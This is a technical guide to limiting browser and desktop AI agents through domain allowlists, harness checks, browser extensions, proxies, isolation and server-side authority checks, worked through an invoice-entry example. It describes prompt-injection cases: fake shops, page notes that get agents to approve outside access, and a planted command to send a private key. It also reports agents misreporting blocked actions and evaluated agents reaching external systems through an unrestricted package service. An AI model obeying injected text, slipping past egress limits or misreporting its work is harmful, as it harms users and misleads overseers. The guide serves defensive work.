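# Restricting AI agents that operate browsers and desktops: domain allowlists, permission tiers and credential blocking

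## How an agent operates a screen and how page text can redirect it

An interface agent is a language model that repeatedly observes a web browser or desktop and acts on it by clicking, typing and navigating. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with such an agent built in, while open-source frameworks such as Browser Use control an ordinary browser from outside. People use these agents to fill in forms, compare products and move records between applications, often in a browser already signed in to their email and work accounts. The agent chooses its next step partly based on what it reads, so a stranger whose text it reads may be able to influence that choice. Organisations that deploy agents therefore restrict which sites the agents may reach, which actions they may take and which accounts and passwords they may use.

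Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to read supplier invoices in a webmail inbox at mail.example and enter them in the company's accounting service at books.example. The bookkeeper is signed in to both. For each invoice, the agent has to copy the supplier's name, invoice number, amount and due date into a draft bill. The task doesn't require it to pay anyone, change a supplier's bank details or send mail, but the bookkeeper's accounts allow all of these actions. Anyone can send email to the inbox the agent will read.

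### From screen to action and back

A language model produces text and cannot press a key. It "only proposes a tool call", as OpenAI puts it, and ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and reports the result. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, breaks this cycle into five steps. The developer's program sends the model a task, inspects the call that comes back, runs every action in it in order, captures the updated screen for the model, and repeats this until the model returns no more calls. Anthropic's *computer use tool* offers the model 17 operations, including taking a screenshot, left-clicking and typing, and the developer's application again runs every call. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model receives a picture of a desktop and returns two calls, a left click at coordinates 512, 742 and a request for a new screenshot.

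Every action therefore passes through code that is separate from the model and can block the action. Many of the limits operators set depend on this.

The model receives the page as a picture, as text, or as both, and OpenAI documents separate methods for pictures and text. When given a picture, the model answers with coordinates. When given text, it usually receives an accessibility snapshot, which lists the page's headings, links, buttons and fields in the form that browsers prepare for screen readers. The harness gives each item a reference. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows a snapshot line for a button named Submit with the reference e12. To press the button, the model returns a click on e12.

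The effect of a click is hard to predict. When an agent sends email through a dedicated tool, the harness can determine the effect of the call in advance. Zverev and colleagues point out that a click may open another page on the same site, send a request to a different site or delete an account. The page's scripts and the site's servers determine which, and the harness doesn't have full access to either.

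Both kinds of observation also discard information that the browser holds, as Iqbal (2026) describes in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. In a browser, the type and source of a piece of content determine what it can do. A link can navigate and a form can submit its fields, but a plain paragraph can do neither, whatever its wording. Once the harness has turned the page into one image or one block of text, the model receives an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button as the same sort of thing. The paragraph still cannot send a request, but its wording may persuade the model to send one. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) argues that browser agents are especially exposed because the page is both where they act and part of the material they reason from.

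### Origins, sessions and the separation between sites

Browsers have long separated pages from people who don't trust one another by origin, which is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. Two pages at mail.example share an origin if both load over https on the usual port. Switching from https to http, adding "www." before the name or specifying port 8080 each produces a different origin. Barth (2011) explains in *The Web Origin Concept*, an internet standards document, that the scheme counts because someone who can tamper with the unencrypted version of a site could otherwise use it to attack the encrypted one.

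Barth concedes that the origin is an imperfect unit. At a university where every student publishes pages under one host name, all the students' sites share an origin, although the students have no reason to trust one another. Any site that shows its own text beside text from its users has the same problem.

Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script from one origin generally may not read another origin's data. It may still send requests to other origins, and a page may display another origin's page inside a frame, a window within the page.

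Reading needs the tighter rule because of sessions. A session is the browser state, chiefly cookies, by which a site recognises a signed-in user. When the bookkeeper signs in to mail.example, the server typically stores an identifier in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with later requests. The server uses that identifier to look up who is making each request. The browser can send cookies with a request even when a different site prompted it. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)*, an introductory guide, explains that without the policy, any malicious page the user visited could fetch the user's mail and read it.

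The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users, so a person can copy a figure from one tab and paste it into another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a manual flow, which the user performs and authorises, and contrasts it with an automated flow, which software performs without the user's explicit involvement. An interface agent is software, but it can move data between sites in the same way a person does. Its interaction history, the running record of instructions, observations and responses, stays available to the model from page to page. When the agent reads an invoice at mail.example, the text enters that history, and the agent can later type it at books.example. It can also type something from the company's accounts into a reply at mail.example. No script crosses from one origin to the other in either case, so the browser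 does not block the transfer.

This can go wrong without any attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of the current page in a text box on that page. If the page frames content from another site, the agent may summarise that as well and so hand it to the site that owns the box. (They tested five agentic browsers and six models, and unauthorised transfers were common enough to matter.)

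Zverev and colleagues argue that applying the same-origin policy to the agent too would be neither sufficient nor necessary. An agent could still leak private account details by posting them in a public comment on the same site. Many legitimate tasks also involve carrying data between sites. The bookkeeper's agent, for example, could not do the invoice task if it were barred from taking anything from mail.example to books.example. The operator needs a way to permit the transfers that the task requires and block the others, and the origin alone is not enough to tell them apart.

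### Prompt injection and who can place the text

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction, although the user did not give it. In a related attack, cross-site scripting, an attacker gets executable code into someone else's page. Websites defend against this well by stripping code out of what users submit. A plain sentence contains no code, so it passes through this filtering unchanged, as Iqbal notes, and becomes dangerous only when an agent reads it.

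Zverev and colleagues list three positions from which an attacker can reach the agent, and they call for different defences.

**The owner of a site** controls everything on it. An email to the bookkeeper might link to a "supplier portal" that a fraudster runs. Such a site may not need hidden instructions, since a convincing imitation can be enough. In a test Iqbal recounts, researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs, the agent filled in the saved address and card details and bought the watch without asking for confirmation. A domain allowlist, a list of the only sites an agent may reach, addresses this attacker directly.

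**A user who posts on a trusted site** controls only part of a page, such as a review, a comment or a support ticket. This is the most worrying kind of attacker for the invoice task. The company that runs mail.example may be honest, but each message in the inbox is written by its sender. Because the agent has to visit the site to do the task, no allowlist that permits the task can keep this attacker out.

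**The supplier of an embedded frame** provides an advertisement or a payment form inside someone else's page. The same-origin policy stops code in the frame from reading the page around it, but the agent may receive the frame's text alongside the page's own. Outside companies also supply scripts that can write directly into the main page, and the browser then attributes what they write to the site. Iqbal found that, across 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard attribution assigned 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. A rule that bases trust on the frame containing the text will miss those elements.

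Page text need not look hostile to redirect an agent. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, gave an agent a page to summarise. A short note on the page presented an access request as an unfinished step in the task, and the agent followed a link and approved an outside application's access to the user's account. In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup, and the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs without a defence. When a harmless note replaced the hostile one, the agent did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs.

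The note contained no command to ignore the user's task, so a filter that searches for such commands would have missed it. Hossen tested only two models, on his own server, which required no password or further confirmation at the approval step. His figure is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a commercial product with its own defences.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, before the web existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. Customers running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so its maintainers gave it permission to write to that directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's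 name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Making the compiler refuse every file name in that directory could block legitimate uses, and making it refuse only the billing file would leave other sensitive files there exposed. He argues that the underlying fault was that the compiler ran with both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which applied to a particular write. His remedy was the capability, a single item that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. A customer without the right to the billing file would then have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

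Web sessions have the same split. Barth (2011) observes in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the standard for cookies, that a web address identifies what a request acts on while a cookie separately authorises it. This allows cross-site request forgery, in which one site makes the browser send a request to an address the attacker chose on another site, and the browser may attach the user's cookie. Servers usually defend against this by accepting a request only if it comes from the site's own form.

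Hossen describes an interface agent as acting with the authority of the user's session while the page designates which link to open, which button to press and which value to enter. The request-forgery defence no longer helps, because the agent loads and submits the genuine form. If a message in the inbox leads the agent to change a supplier's bank details at books.example, the server receives a well-formed request in a valid session, much as it would from the bookkeeper. A defender can reduce the session's authority or check what the page designated against what the user asked for, but telling the model to be careful does neither.

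### Deterministic limits and probabilistic defences

A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Developers train models to rank the user's instructions above text from a page, add warnings to the agent's prompt, and run classifiers that look for suspicious content. According to Zverev and colleagues, most defences in use are of this kind, and attackers who adapt their text to the defence have repeatedly got past them. The protection can also vary with untested details. Hossen added an instruction saying that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. On one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 had succeeded on an earlier version of the pages, which used more explicit labels and wording. These samples are small, but a developer who had tested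 only the earlier pages would have greatly overestimated the protection.

A deterministic limit is a rule that ordinary code enforces without relying on the model's judgement. For example, the harness can check the next page's origin against a list and refuse to load the page if its origin is absent. Text on the page cannot change the result of this check. Zverev and colleagues test such rules strictly. They assume that an attacker dictates the model's output once it has read untrusted text, and they ask what the remaining code would still allow. An operator can apply the same test to any proposed limit.

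A deterministic limit guarantees only its own rule. An allowlist containing only mail.example and books.example keeps the agent off every other site, but it still permits a fraudulent bill at books.example. A rule also depends on the facts that the code receives, such as whether text came from the site or from an advertiser. Tighter rules exclude more attacks, but they also block more work or require more approvals. The model's judgement is still useful in cases that no rule describes, such as an invoice for ten times the supplier's usual amount, but it is weak as the only protection for the company's bank account against instructions in a stranger's email.

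### Where, what and with whose authority

A policy for an interface agent has to specify where the agent may go, what it may do there, and with whose authority it acts. For the invoice task, it has to cover the two sites, the links in suppliers' messages, and the data that may pass from one site to the other. It also has to distinguish reading a message and saving a draft bill from paying, editing bank details and sending mail, although each of these actions may take only a click. Finally, it has to specify whether the agent works in the bookkeeper's own session, with all the bookkeeper's permissions, or through an account at books.example that can only create drafts.

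One safeguard can make up for a weakness in another. If the model follows instructions in a hostile email, the allowlist does not help, because the agent is already on a permitted site. Requiring a person to approve payments may prevent the damage, provided the harness recognises the action as a payment. An account that cannot make payments prevents it even if the harness does not recognise the action.

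## Choosing where each limit is enforced

Before a click by the bookkeeper's agent at books.example can change the company's accounts, the model must propose the click, the harness must carry it out, the browser must send a request over the network, and the accounting service's server must act on that request. An operator can put a limit at any of these points, or around the whole machine the agent runs on.

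The points where a limit can be enforced differ in what information is available there. The bookkeeper's request is available at the start of the chain, while the effect of a click is certain only at the end. The points also differ in how easily an action can bypass them, and a check on one route does little good if the agent can reach the same result by another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, uses the established term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every request pass a check before it takes effect.

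### Instructions to the model

An instruction can cover anything the model can recognise. The operator can tell the model to leave suppliers' bank details alone and to question unusually large invoices, without knowing how books.example implements either. Such instructions take minutes to write and need nobody else's cooperation. But an instruction cannot stop an action, because the harness will still carry out whatever the model proposes.

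The protection also depends heavily on the model. In one of Hossen's control tests, the user's task authorised access to one account while the page asked for access to another. GPT-5.5 submitted no approval in eight runs, and its answers included a note about the mismatch. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the page's account in all five runs. An operator who switches models may therefore lose the protection even if the prompt stays the same.

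### Checks in the harness

The harness receives each proposed action before it happens. It also holds the user's task and a record of what the agent has read. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, describes a simple use of this position. His harness looks up the label of the element that the model wants to click. If the label contains a word such as "delete", "refund" or "transfer", the harness refuses the click until the user confirms it. (Vardanyan founded a browser-agent company and writes from its experience.)

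A rule that matches the labels on buttons and links takes only a few lines of code, and text elsewhere on the page cannot override it. But labels are written for people, so the rule would miss a payment button labelled "Continue" and would delay a click on a harmless link to an article about refunds.

Iqbal's harness classifies elements by type instead of wording. It applies 76 rules, with 14 adjustments for context, to determine what each element can do under web standards. It can then reject a click on a heading that sits outside any link or button. The rules can show that a button works, but not what it does. Iqbal therefore classes submitting a form and following a link as actions with undetermined effects, and leaves a separate layer to decide whether a request is a purchase. In the plans for 1,091 ordinary tasks, 45% of the steps were classed as undetermined, though that includes steps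 that only read text.

A harness check can also miss some of the ways an agent can act. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent forbidden to navigate directly to a site reached it by clicking a search result. The check should therefore apply to every address the browser is about to load, however the agent got there. More broadly, *ActPlane* (2026) points out that a harness can check only the requests that pass through it, so if the agent starts another program, that program can act unchecked. This matters a good deal for an agent that can open a terminal on a desktop, but little for one confined to browser tabs.

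### The semantic gap

In computer security, the mismatch between a rule and the information available to enforce it is called the semantic gap. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) gives the classic example of a tool that monitors a virtual machine from outside. The tool reads raw machine state, but the security rules refer to things such as files and processes, so the tool has to reconstruct these before it can apply the rules.

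For the invoice task, the operator's rule is "save drafts but do not pay", but the harness may receive only a click on a pair of coordinates. Meng and colleagues point out that a rule permitting clicks at certain coordinates would make no sense, because what lies there depends on the site, the state of the page and the screen's resolution. An accessibility snapshot helps by naming the button, but the site's code still determines whether the click follows a link or deletes an account.

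Checks closer to the hardware generally cover more programs but have less information about what a program's actions mean. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of a browser. The operating system can restrict which files the browser writes, but only the browser can decide which cookies go to which site.

### Browser policies and extensions

An organisation can manage the agent's browser through policies that page content cannot change. These policies can restrict which sites the browser loads and prevent the agent from changing the browser's settings. A browser extension can go further by inspecting individual requests and reading the page for details they leave out.

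Meng and colleagues built CELLMATE, their system for restricting browser agents, as an extension because extensions work in an ordinary copy of Chrome. But another extension with similar privileges could interfere with it. Building the check into the browser itself would remove that weakness, but someone would have to maintain a custom browser or persuade the vendor to adopt the change.

CELLMATE addresses the semantic gap by checking the request that follows a click rather than the click itself. An action that changes data on a website normally sends a request to the site's server, and the request's address and contents usually identify the operation. CELLMATE's site map matches requests to named actions. For Amazon, one pattern corresponds to viewing the cart and another to placing an order. A map for books.example would have separate entries for saving a draft bill, paying it and editing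 a supplier's bank details.

Policies then allow the named actions, deny them, or allow them only on a condition, such as an order total of at most $50. The total sometimes appears only on the page, so the extension reads it there and stores it until the order is sent. A spending limit alone would permit two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one.

CELLMATE selects the policies for a task before the agent reads any page. A language model receives the user's task and predicts which sites the task requires. For each site, the model then reads descriptions of the ready-made policies and picks the smallest set that would let the agent finish. The user can correct the selection before confirming it, after which it stays fixed unless the user changes it. A hostile page cannot influence the selection because the model making it has read nothing from the web.

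A model still selects the policies, and it can make mistakes. Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, and each model chose exactly the right policies in at least 94% of the tasks in every category. Some errors granted more than the task required, and others granted less. Filling in details such as spending limits was harder, and on the 32 shopping tasks that needed them, the models got both the policies and the details right in 81% to 97% of cases. CELLMATE relies on the user to notice the mistakes, which is a weak check if the user confirms without reading.

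To test CELLMATE's enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker already fully controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted attacks on GitLab, a code-hosting service, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. The active policy allowed only reading and writing issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts. This is a stricter test than checking whether a particular piece of text can trick a model, but every attack required an action outside the policy.

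CELLMATE added a small delay of 7.25% to 15% to a scripted sequence of 11 page visits on GitLab. The sequence took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE, 14.94 seconds with a site map of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300. The test did not include a language model. In real use the agent also waits for the model, so the relative delay should be smaller.

The site map is likely to be a bigger burden than the delay. The researchers mapped 51 GitLab operations by hand, and GitLab is open source. They expect websites to publish their own maps. If books.example doesn't, the bookkeeper's company would have to work out the requests from the browser's traffic and recheck them whenever the site changed. CELLMATE adds no protection against an operation that the map omits or describes wrongly.

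There are also things CELLMATE does not attempt to track:

- It does not follow data from one page to another. If the agent reads a figure at books.example and puts it in a permitted message, the extension checks only whether the policy permits the message.
- It "cannot prevent misuse of actions that are intentionally permitted by policy", in the researchers' words. A draft bill based on a forged invoice is still a draft bill.
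- It does not inspect WebSocket traffic. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open for live updates, and sites often use their own formats for the messages on it.

### Network proxies

A network proxy is a server through which a machine sends its outgoing traffic. If the operator blocks every other way out, a proxy covers all the programs on the machine, including any that bypass the harness and the browser. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which concerns coding agents, treats limits on outgoing connections as mandatory. It recommends a narrow allowlist and restrictions on which servers may look up host names, because these lookups can carry data out.

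For an https connection, the proxy normally receives the host name but not the full address or the contents of a form, unless the organisation also decrypts the traffic. It can block a fraudster's supplier portal, but it cannot distinguish a saved draft from a payment at books.example. Meng and colleagues add that a machine-wide rule may also affect unrelated programs. A proxy is therefore better suited to a machine that only the agent uses than to the bookkeeper's own laptop.

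A permitted service may also make connections of its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' direct connections were restricted, but the restriction did not cover a shared service they used for downloading software packages, which could send requests to the internet for them. The fix is to check what a service can send, and to whom, before adding it to the allowlist. The bookkeeper's allowlist has the same problem in a milder form, because mail.example can send a message to anyone.

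### A separate machine or user account

Isolation limits what the agent can reach if the other checks fail. The simplest method is to run the agent under its own user account on the computer. Ordinary file permissions can then keep it out of the bookkeeper's documents and the browser profile that holds cookies for the bookkeeper's other sites.

A virtual machine provides stronger separation. It is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and enforces file permissions. Two user accounts on one computer share a kernel, and NVIDIA warns that many lighter sandboxes, including ordinary containers, do too. A flaw in a shared kernel could let hostile code take over the whole computer. The same flaw in a virtual machine's kernel would give the attacker control of only the simulated computer.

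NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation for coding agents, which run arbitrary code by design. The case is weaker for the bookkeeper's agent, because scripts from web pages run inside the browser's own sandbox. A separate user account may be enough for that agent. If an agent controls a whole desktop and can install or start programs, a virtual machine seems well worth setting up.

According to NVIDIA, the time and expense of running the agent's machine are often modest compared with those of the model's calls. Upkeep takes more attention because files and saved credentials build up in a machine that stays in use. NVIDIA suggests either creating a fresh environment for each task or rebuilding the existing one on a schedule, such as weekly.

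Isolation limits which resources the agent can access but doesn't control which buttons it clicks. *ActPlane* adds that when the operating system blocks something, it often returns an error with little information about what went wrong, so the agent may waste steps on it. Isolation also doesn't protect whatever the operator puts inside. If the bookkeeper signs in to books.example from the virtual machine with full permissions, the agent can pay a bill from there as easily as from the laptop. NVIDIA advises starting with no credentials and adding only those the task requires.

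### Checks at the receiving service

Every route to the company's accounts ends at the server of books.example, so a check there is the hardest to avoid. Unlike the harness, the server also has an exact record of the operation each request would perform. But it has no record of why the request was made, so the confused deputy problem arises here too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a version with two agents, which makes the reason even harder to trace. The first agent is only allowed to read invoices, but text in a message leads it to ask a second agent, which handles finance, for a payment. The first agent doesn't pass on its read-only restriction, so the second sends the service a valid request.

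If the agent's account can only create drafts, the server will refuse any payment, whatever caused the request. This is easy to set up where the service offers such a role, but it doesn't help when an action is right for one task and wrong for another.

Hossen's authority envelope gate deals with those cases by giving the server an envelope, which is a list of the exact actions that the user's task authorises. The list is fixed before the agent opens any page. An entry for an access request specifies the outside application and the account it may use. An entry for registering an address to receive billing events is the address itself. The server completes a request only if it matches an entry. A task that asks only for a summary authorises no such action, so its envelope is empty.

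Hossen tested the gate with agents built on Browser Use. A local server hosted the page with the injected note and the page with the sensitive action on separate origins. It recorded each approval or registration that went through, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account. Besides the attack runs and the runs with a harmless note, Hossen included runs in which the user's task asked for the action and gave its exact details, so a defence that refused everything would fail those runs.

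Without a defence, all 73 attacks succeeded. With the written instruction on Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded, and only 9 of the 10 approvals the user had asked for went through. With the gate in place, the agent attempted the unauthorised action in all 70 attack runs, sometimes repeatedly, and the server rejected all 103 requests. The gate also allowed all 73 authorised runs.

The 70 rejections are weak evidence that the check works, because an empty envelope cannot match anything. They do confirm that the agents kept trying, so the check has to hold on every attempt. The test with the two accounts is more informative, because an envelope that named only the application would have let Claude Haiku 4.5 approve access to the wrong account, whereas Hossen's version caught all five attempts.

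The 73 authorised runs depended on the server having a correct envelope. Hossen had written the envelope in advance for 40 of them. For the other 33, a program extracted it from the task, but that program recognised only the wordings used in the experiment. The result shows that the comparison works, but not how often an operator could derive the right envelope from an ordinary request.

Another difficulty is that the gate rejects any value that the user has left for a page to supply, even when the page is legitimate. The user can get round this by repeating the request with the value included. In the invoice task, the bookkeeper can't do that for amounts and due dates, because finding them is the agent's job. An envelope for this task could authorise draft bills and exclude payments, but it could not check the amount on each draft.

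*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a partial solution for values the user doesn't know in advance. Each service signs the values it returns, and the next service checks the signature and repeats the calculation the task implies. In the paper's example, the user wants to transfer a quarter of a bank balance if the balance is above 1,000. The second bank receives a signed balance of 1,200, checks the condition and calculates the transfer of 300 itself. The method suits values that a service can confirm. A signature from mail.example could establish that a message contained a certain amount, but not that the company owed it.

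Both designs need the service's cooperation. For Hossen's gate, the server must detect that an agent is controlling the session, and it must receive the envelope through a channel that page text cannot alter. Hossen ran the server himself, so he could meet both requirements. A company that uses an agent on its own applications also controls the server, but the customer of an outside accounting service doesn't. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a standard file in which sites publish their rules for agents, but it leaves enforcement to each site, so a published rule alone would not stop a payment.

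Hossen notes that a proxy or the agent's browser could make some of these comparisons instead of the service if the request contains all the relevant values, as a request to register an address does. This doesn't work for approving a pending access request, because the server holds the details of what is being approved.

The gate also doesn't protect the user from a misleading report by the agent. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the server blocked, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step. A user who followed this advice would complete the attack by hand. In two other runs, the answer wrongly stated that the access had been approved. Hossen proposes showing the user the service's decision directly and treating the agent's summary as text that a page may have influenced.

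### Placing the rules for the invoice task

The table below places each rule at a point that has enough information to apply it and that the agent cannot easily bypass. Some placements depend on what the two services offer. For instance, if books.example has no role limited to drafts, a browser extension with a site map is the next best place to block payments.

| Rule for the invoice task | Where to enforce it | What can still go wrong |
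|---|---|---|
| Visit only mail.example and books.example, even when a message contains a link | Browser policy, with a network proxy behind it | The agent can misuse the two permitted sites |
| Read messages but send none | Browser extension that blocks the sending request, or read-only access if mail.example offers it | The extension may miss a sending route that its site map omits |
| Save draft bills, but make no payments and change no bank details | The service, through an account limited to drafts | A forged invoice can become a draft |
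| Approve no outside application's access | Browser extension that blocks all such approvals, since this task never needs one | The agent may advise the bookkeeper to approve it |
| Copy only the supplier's name, invoice number, amount and due date | Harness, which holds both what the agent read and what it is about to type | The right field may contain a false value |
| Stay out of the bookkeeper's files and other signed-in accounts | Separate user account, or a virtual machine if the agent operates a whole desktop | The agent can use any credentials the operator adds |
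| Query an invoice far above the supplier's usual amount | Instruction to the model, with the bookkeeper reviewing the drafts | The model may overlook the amount or accept a false explanation |

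## Writing and maintaining a domain allowlist

The rule that keeps the bookkeeper's agent on mail.example and books.example fits on one line. To enforce it, software must check whether each address the browser is about to load belongs to one of those sites, and products check this differently. The operator has to work out which hosts the task needs, how broadly each entry should match and which kinds of request the list should cover.

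### Listing what the task needs

An operator can start by doing the task by hand in a fresh browser profile and recording the hosts that appear. The user's description of the task will often leave some out, because signing in may go through a separate host and a webmail service may keep attachments on another. The open-source framework Browser Use has an option, listed in its settings reference *All Parameters*, that saves the browser's network traffic to a file. The operator can extract the hosts from that file after a trial run.

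The file will contain more hosts than the agent has to visit. A page at books.example may load fonts, scripts and usage trackers from several other companies. The navigation list should contain only the hosts that the agent must open as pages. Hosts that only supply parts of a page need a separate decision, because adding them to the navigation list would let the agent browse them too.

For the invoice task, the list starts with https://mail.example and https://books.example. If the mail service keeps attachments at files.mail.example, the operator adds that host as a separate entry. Suppliers' sites stay off the list, even if a few send links instead of attachments. The bookkeeper can download those invoices by hand, or the operator can add a supplier's host after checking it against the company's existing records.

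Amazon Web Services advises customers to allow the specific endpoints an agent needs rather than whole categories. It also helps to record who requested each entry, for which task, and when someone should review it.

### Allowlist or blocklist

A blocklist permits every site it doesn't name, including any domain a fraudster registers after the list is written. When the operator knows the sites in advance, as in the invoice task, an allowlist is clearly better. A blocklist makes sense mainly for open-ended work, such as comparing prices across shops that nobody can list beforehand, and preferably in a browser with no signed-in accounts.

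Some vendors maintain blocklists by category. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced an August 2025 trial of a browser extension that lets the company's Claude models operate Chrome. Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content from the start. According to its *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the extension still cannot open adult sites or known pirated-content sites, but it now asks for permission before opening a financial site. The same page strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts.

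Anthropic also acknowledges that it has probably missed some sites in these categories. An operator has to test whether an accounting service such as books.example counts as financial, because the category name doesn't make this clear. AWS sells a firewall with ready-made categories, such as gambling and social networking, and updates them as new domains appear. This saves work, but the categories describe a site's subject, not whether it is honest, so a fake supplier portal may not fit any of them.

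Anthropic recommends a restrictive allowlist for organisations with sensitive data. For organisations that have switched on its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, the extension is initially off. Once an owner turns it on, it cannot open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes this default.

Many products accept both an allowlist and a blocklist, but they resolve conflicts between them differently. Suppose a company allows every subdomain of books.example but blocks pay.books.example. In Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and computer work, a block takes precedence when several site rules match, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. In Browser Use, the allowlist takes precedence, so the agent could apparently open the payment site. Browser Use operators should therefore list the exact hosts they want to allow,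 instead of allowing every subdomain and trying to block some of them.

### One task, one user or the whole organisation

Claude in Chrome has lists at all three levels. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which the model turns the user's prompt into a plan that names the sites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, the agent needs separate approval for any other site. Users can also grant a site lasting permission, which they can review or revoke in the extension's settings. Administrators on business plans can set an allowlist and a blocklist for everyone, and the blocklist overrides any permissions that individual users have granted.

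The levels work best when each can only narrow the one above it. An organisation's list has to cover every approved task, so it grows. If it holds 60 sites and an invoice agent needs only two of them, the agent can reach 58 unnecessary sites unless it has its own list. Vardanyan argues more broadly for specialised agents with limits in code over agents built for general browsing, and a specialised agent can have a very short list.

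OpenAI lets administrators apply a policy to a whole workspace or to selected groups, and members cannot relax its requirements. Codex processes policies from top to bottom, and an administrator can mark one so that, when it matches, Codex skips every policy below it, including the baseline for the whole workspace. If marked this way, a policy written only to let the accounts team download files could remove the company's site restrictions for that team. OpenAI's procedure includes previewing the policy for an affected user, which should reveal the mistake.

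Operators also have to decide whether a list restricts only the agent or the user as well. Anthropic's administrator lists restrict only the agent. According to Anthropic, if a user types a blocked address into the browser built into its desktop app, the page loads under a warning banner and the agent's tools stop working there. A managed Chrome policy applies to the browser itself, so it would block the user from the same sites, which is a good reason to give the agent its own browser.

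### Deriving the list from the task

Most users won't make the effort to write a separate list for every task. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft the list.

The model proposes which domains, files and commands the task needs and which the agent should not touch. As in CELLMATE, this happens before the agent reads any page, when the conversation contains only the user's task. The user can edit the proposal before confirming it. The operator also sets baseline rules for the whole deployment, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, that neither the model nor the user can override.

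Once the allow and deny lists are in place, ordinary code checks each proposed tool call against them. It refuses anything on a deny list, even if an allow list also matches, and permits anything that matches only an allow list. If neither matches, it asks the user and refuses the call if no answer arrives in time. When a call involves several things, such as a file and a domain, the code applies the strictest decision.

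In the paper's worked example, a user wants a summary of three posts from a public text-sharing site. The task's rules allow the posts' address, a folder for the summary, and the tools for fetching, reading and writing. One post contains hostile instructions, and the model proposes a command to send a private key to an outside server. ClawGuard blocks the command because the task's rules forbid commands and the baseline forbids reading the key. The domain rule did not keep the hostile text out because the text was on the permitted site.

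That example also shows that an allowlist entry can admit more than it appears to. The confirmed rule names one page, yet requests for other posts on the same host pass. ClawGuard's check extracts the target domain, so the entry seems to allow the whole site. On a site where anyone can post, the user has approved access to strangers' posts as well as the page named on the screen.

Zhao and colleagues tested five models on six collections of attacks, three of which placed instructions in web pages and other retrieved content. Even without ClawGuard, the models resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks in those three collections, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of them, which left little room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues claim in their introduction that every model had 100% protection with ClawGuard, but in their results for one collection, 0.92% of attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2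 and 0.18% of attacks on Qwen3.5 still succeeded.

ClawGuard made a bigger difference when the instructions were in tool descriptions or in skill files, which are reusable directions that an agent loads. For skill files, the average share of attacks prevented rose from 56.67% to 86.67%. In the two collections that targeted tools, it rose from 62.10% to 89.50% and from 75.86% to 94.21%.

These figures cover the whole system, including its rules on files and commands, so they don't measure the domain list alone. The researchers also automatically refused every request for approval, whereas a real user might approve some. The agents they tested called tools such as a page fetcher. For an agent that clicks through an interface, the list would also have to cover any address a click opens.

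The plans in Claude in Chrome follow a similar idea, but the model may receive a screenshot of a page before it drafts the list of sites. Anthropic notes that the extension captures the active tab when the user opens its side panel. A cautious user can open the panel on a blank tab, but should still read the list before approving it.

### How much an entry admits

The same allowlist entry can admit one host in one product and thousands in another. The products below include Playwright MCP, Microsoft's tool for letting a model control a browser; Browserbase, which rents out browsers that run in its own cloud; and Chrome. Their rules come from Playwright's *Configuration*, Browserbase's *Allowed Domains* and Google's *URL blocklist filter format*. Browserbase still labels its allowed-domains feature experimental.

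| Product | What an entry for books.example admits | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | That host over https; a `*.` in front adds its subdomains | Wildcards stop working in lists of 100 entries or more |
| Playwright MCP | The origin as the operator writes it | The list does not affect redirects |
| Browserbase | That host and all its subdomains | The list covers only pages that load in the main frame |
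| Google Chrome URL filters | That host and all its subdomains | A dot before the host excludes the subdomains |
| OpenAI Codex | One origin; a pattern can cover several hosts | A matching Block rule overrides an Allow rule |

Exact hosts are a safer default than wildcards. A company may run its accounting service at books.example and a public forum, where customers write the text, at community.books.example. A wildcard covering all subdomains of books.example would admit the forum too. Hosting services often give each customer a subdomain, so a wildcard for one would admit sites from thousands of strangers. PromptArmor, a security company, advises against any wildcard that admits sites with user-generated content. Browser Use rejects wildcards in the last part of a name, which would match the same name under every country's ending.

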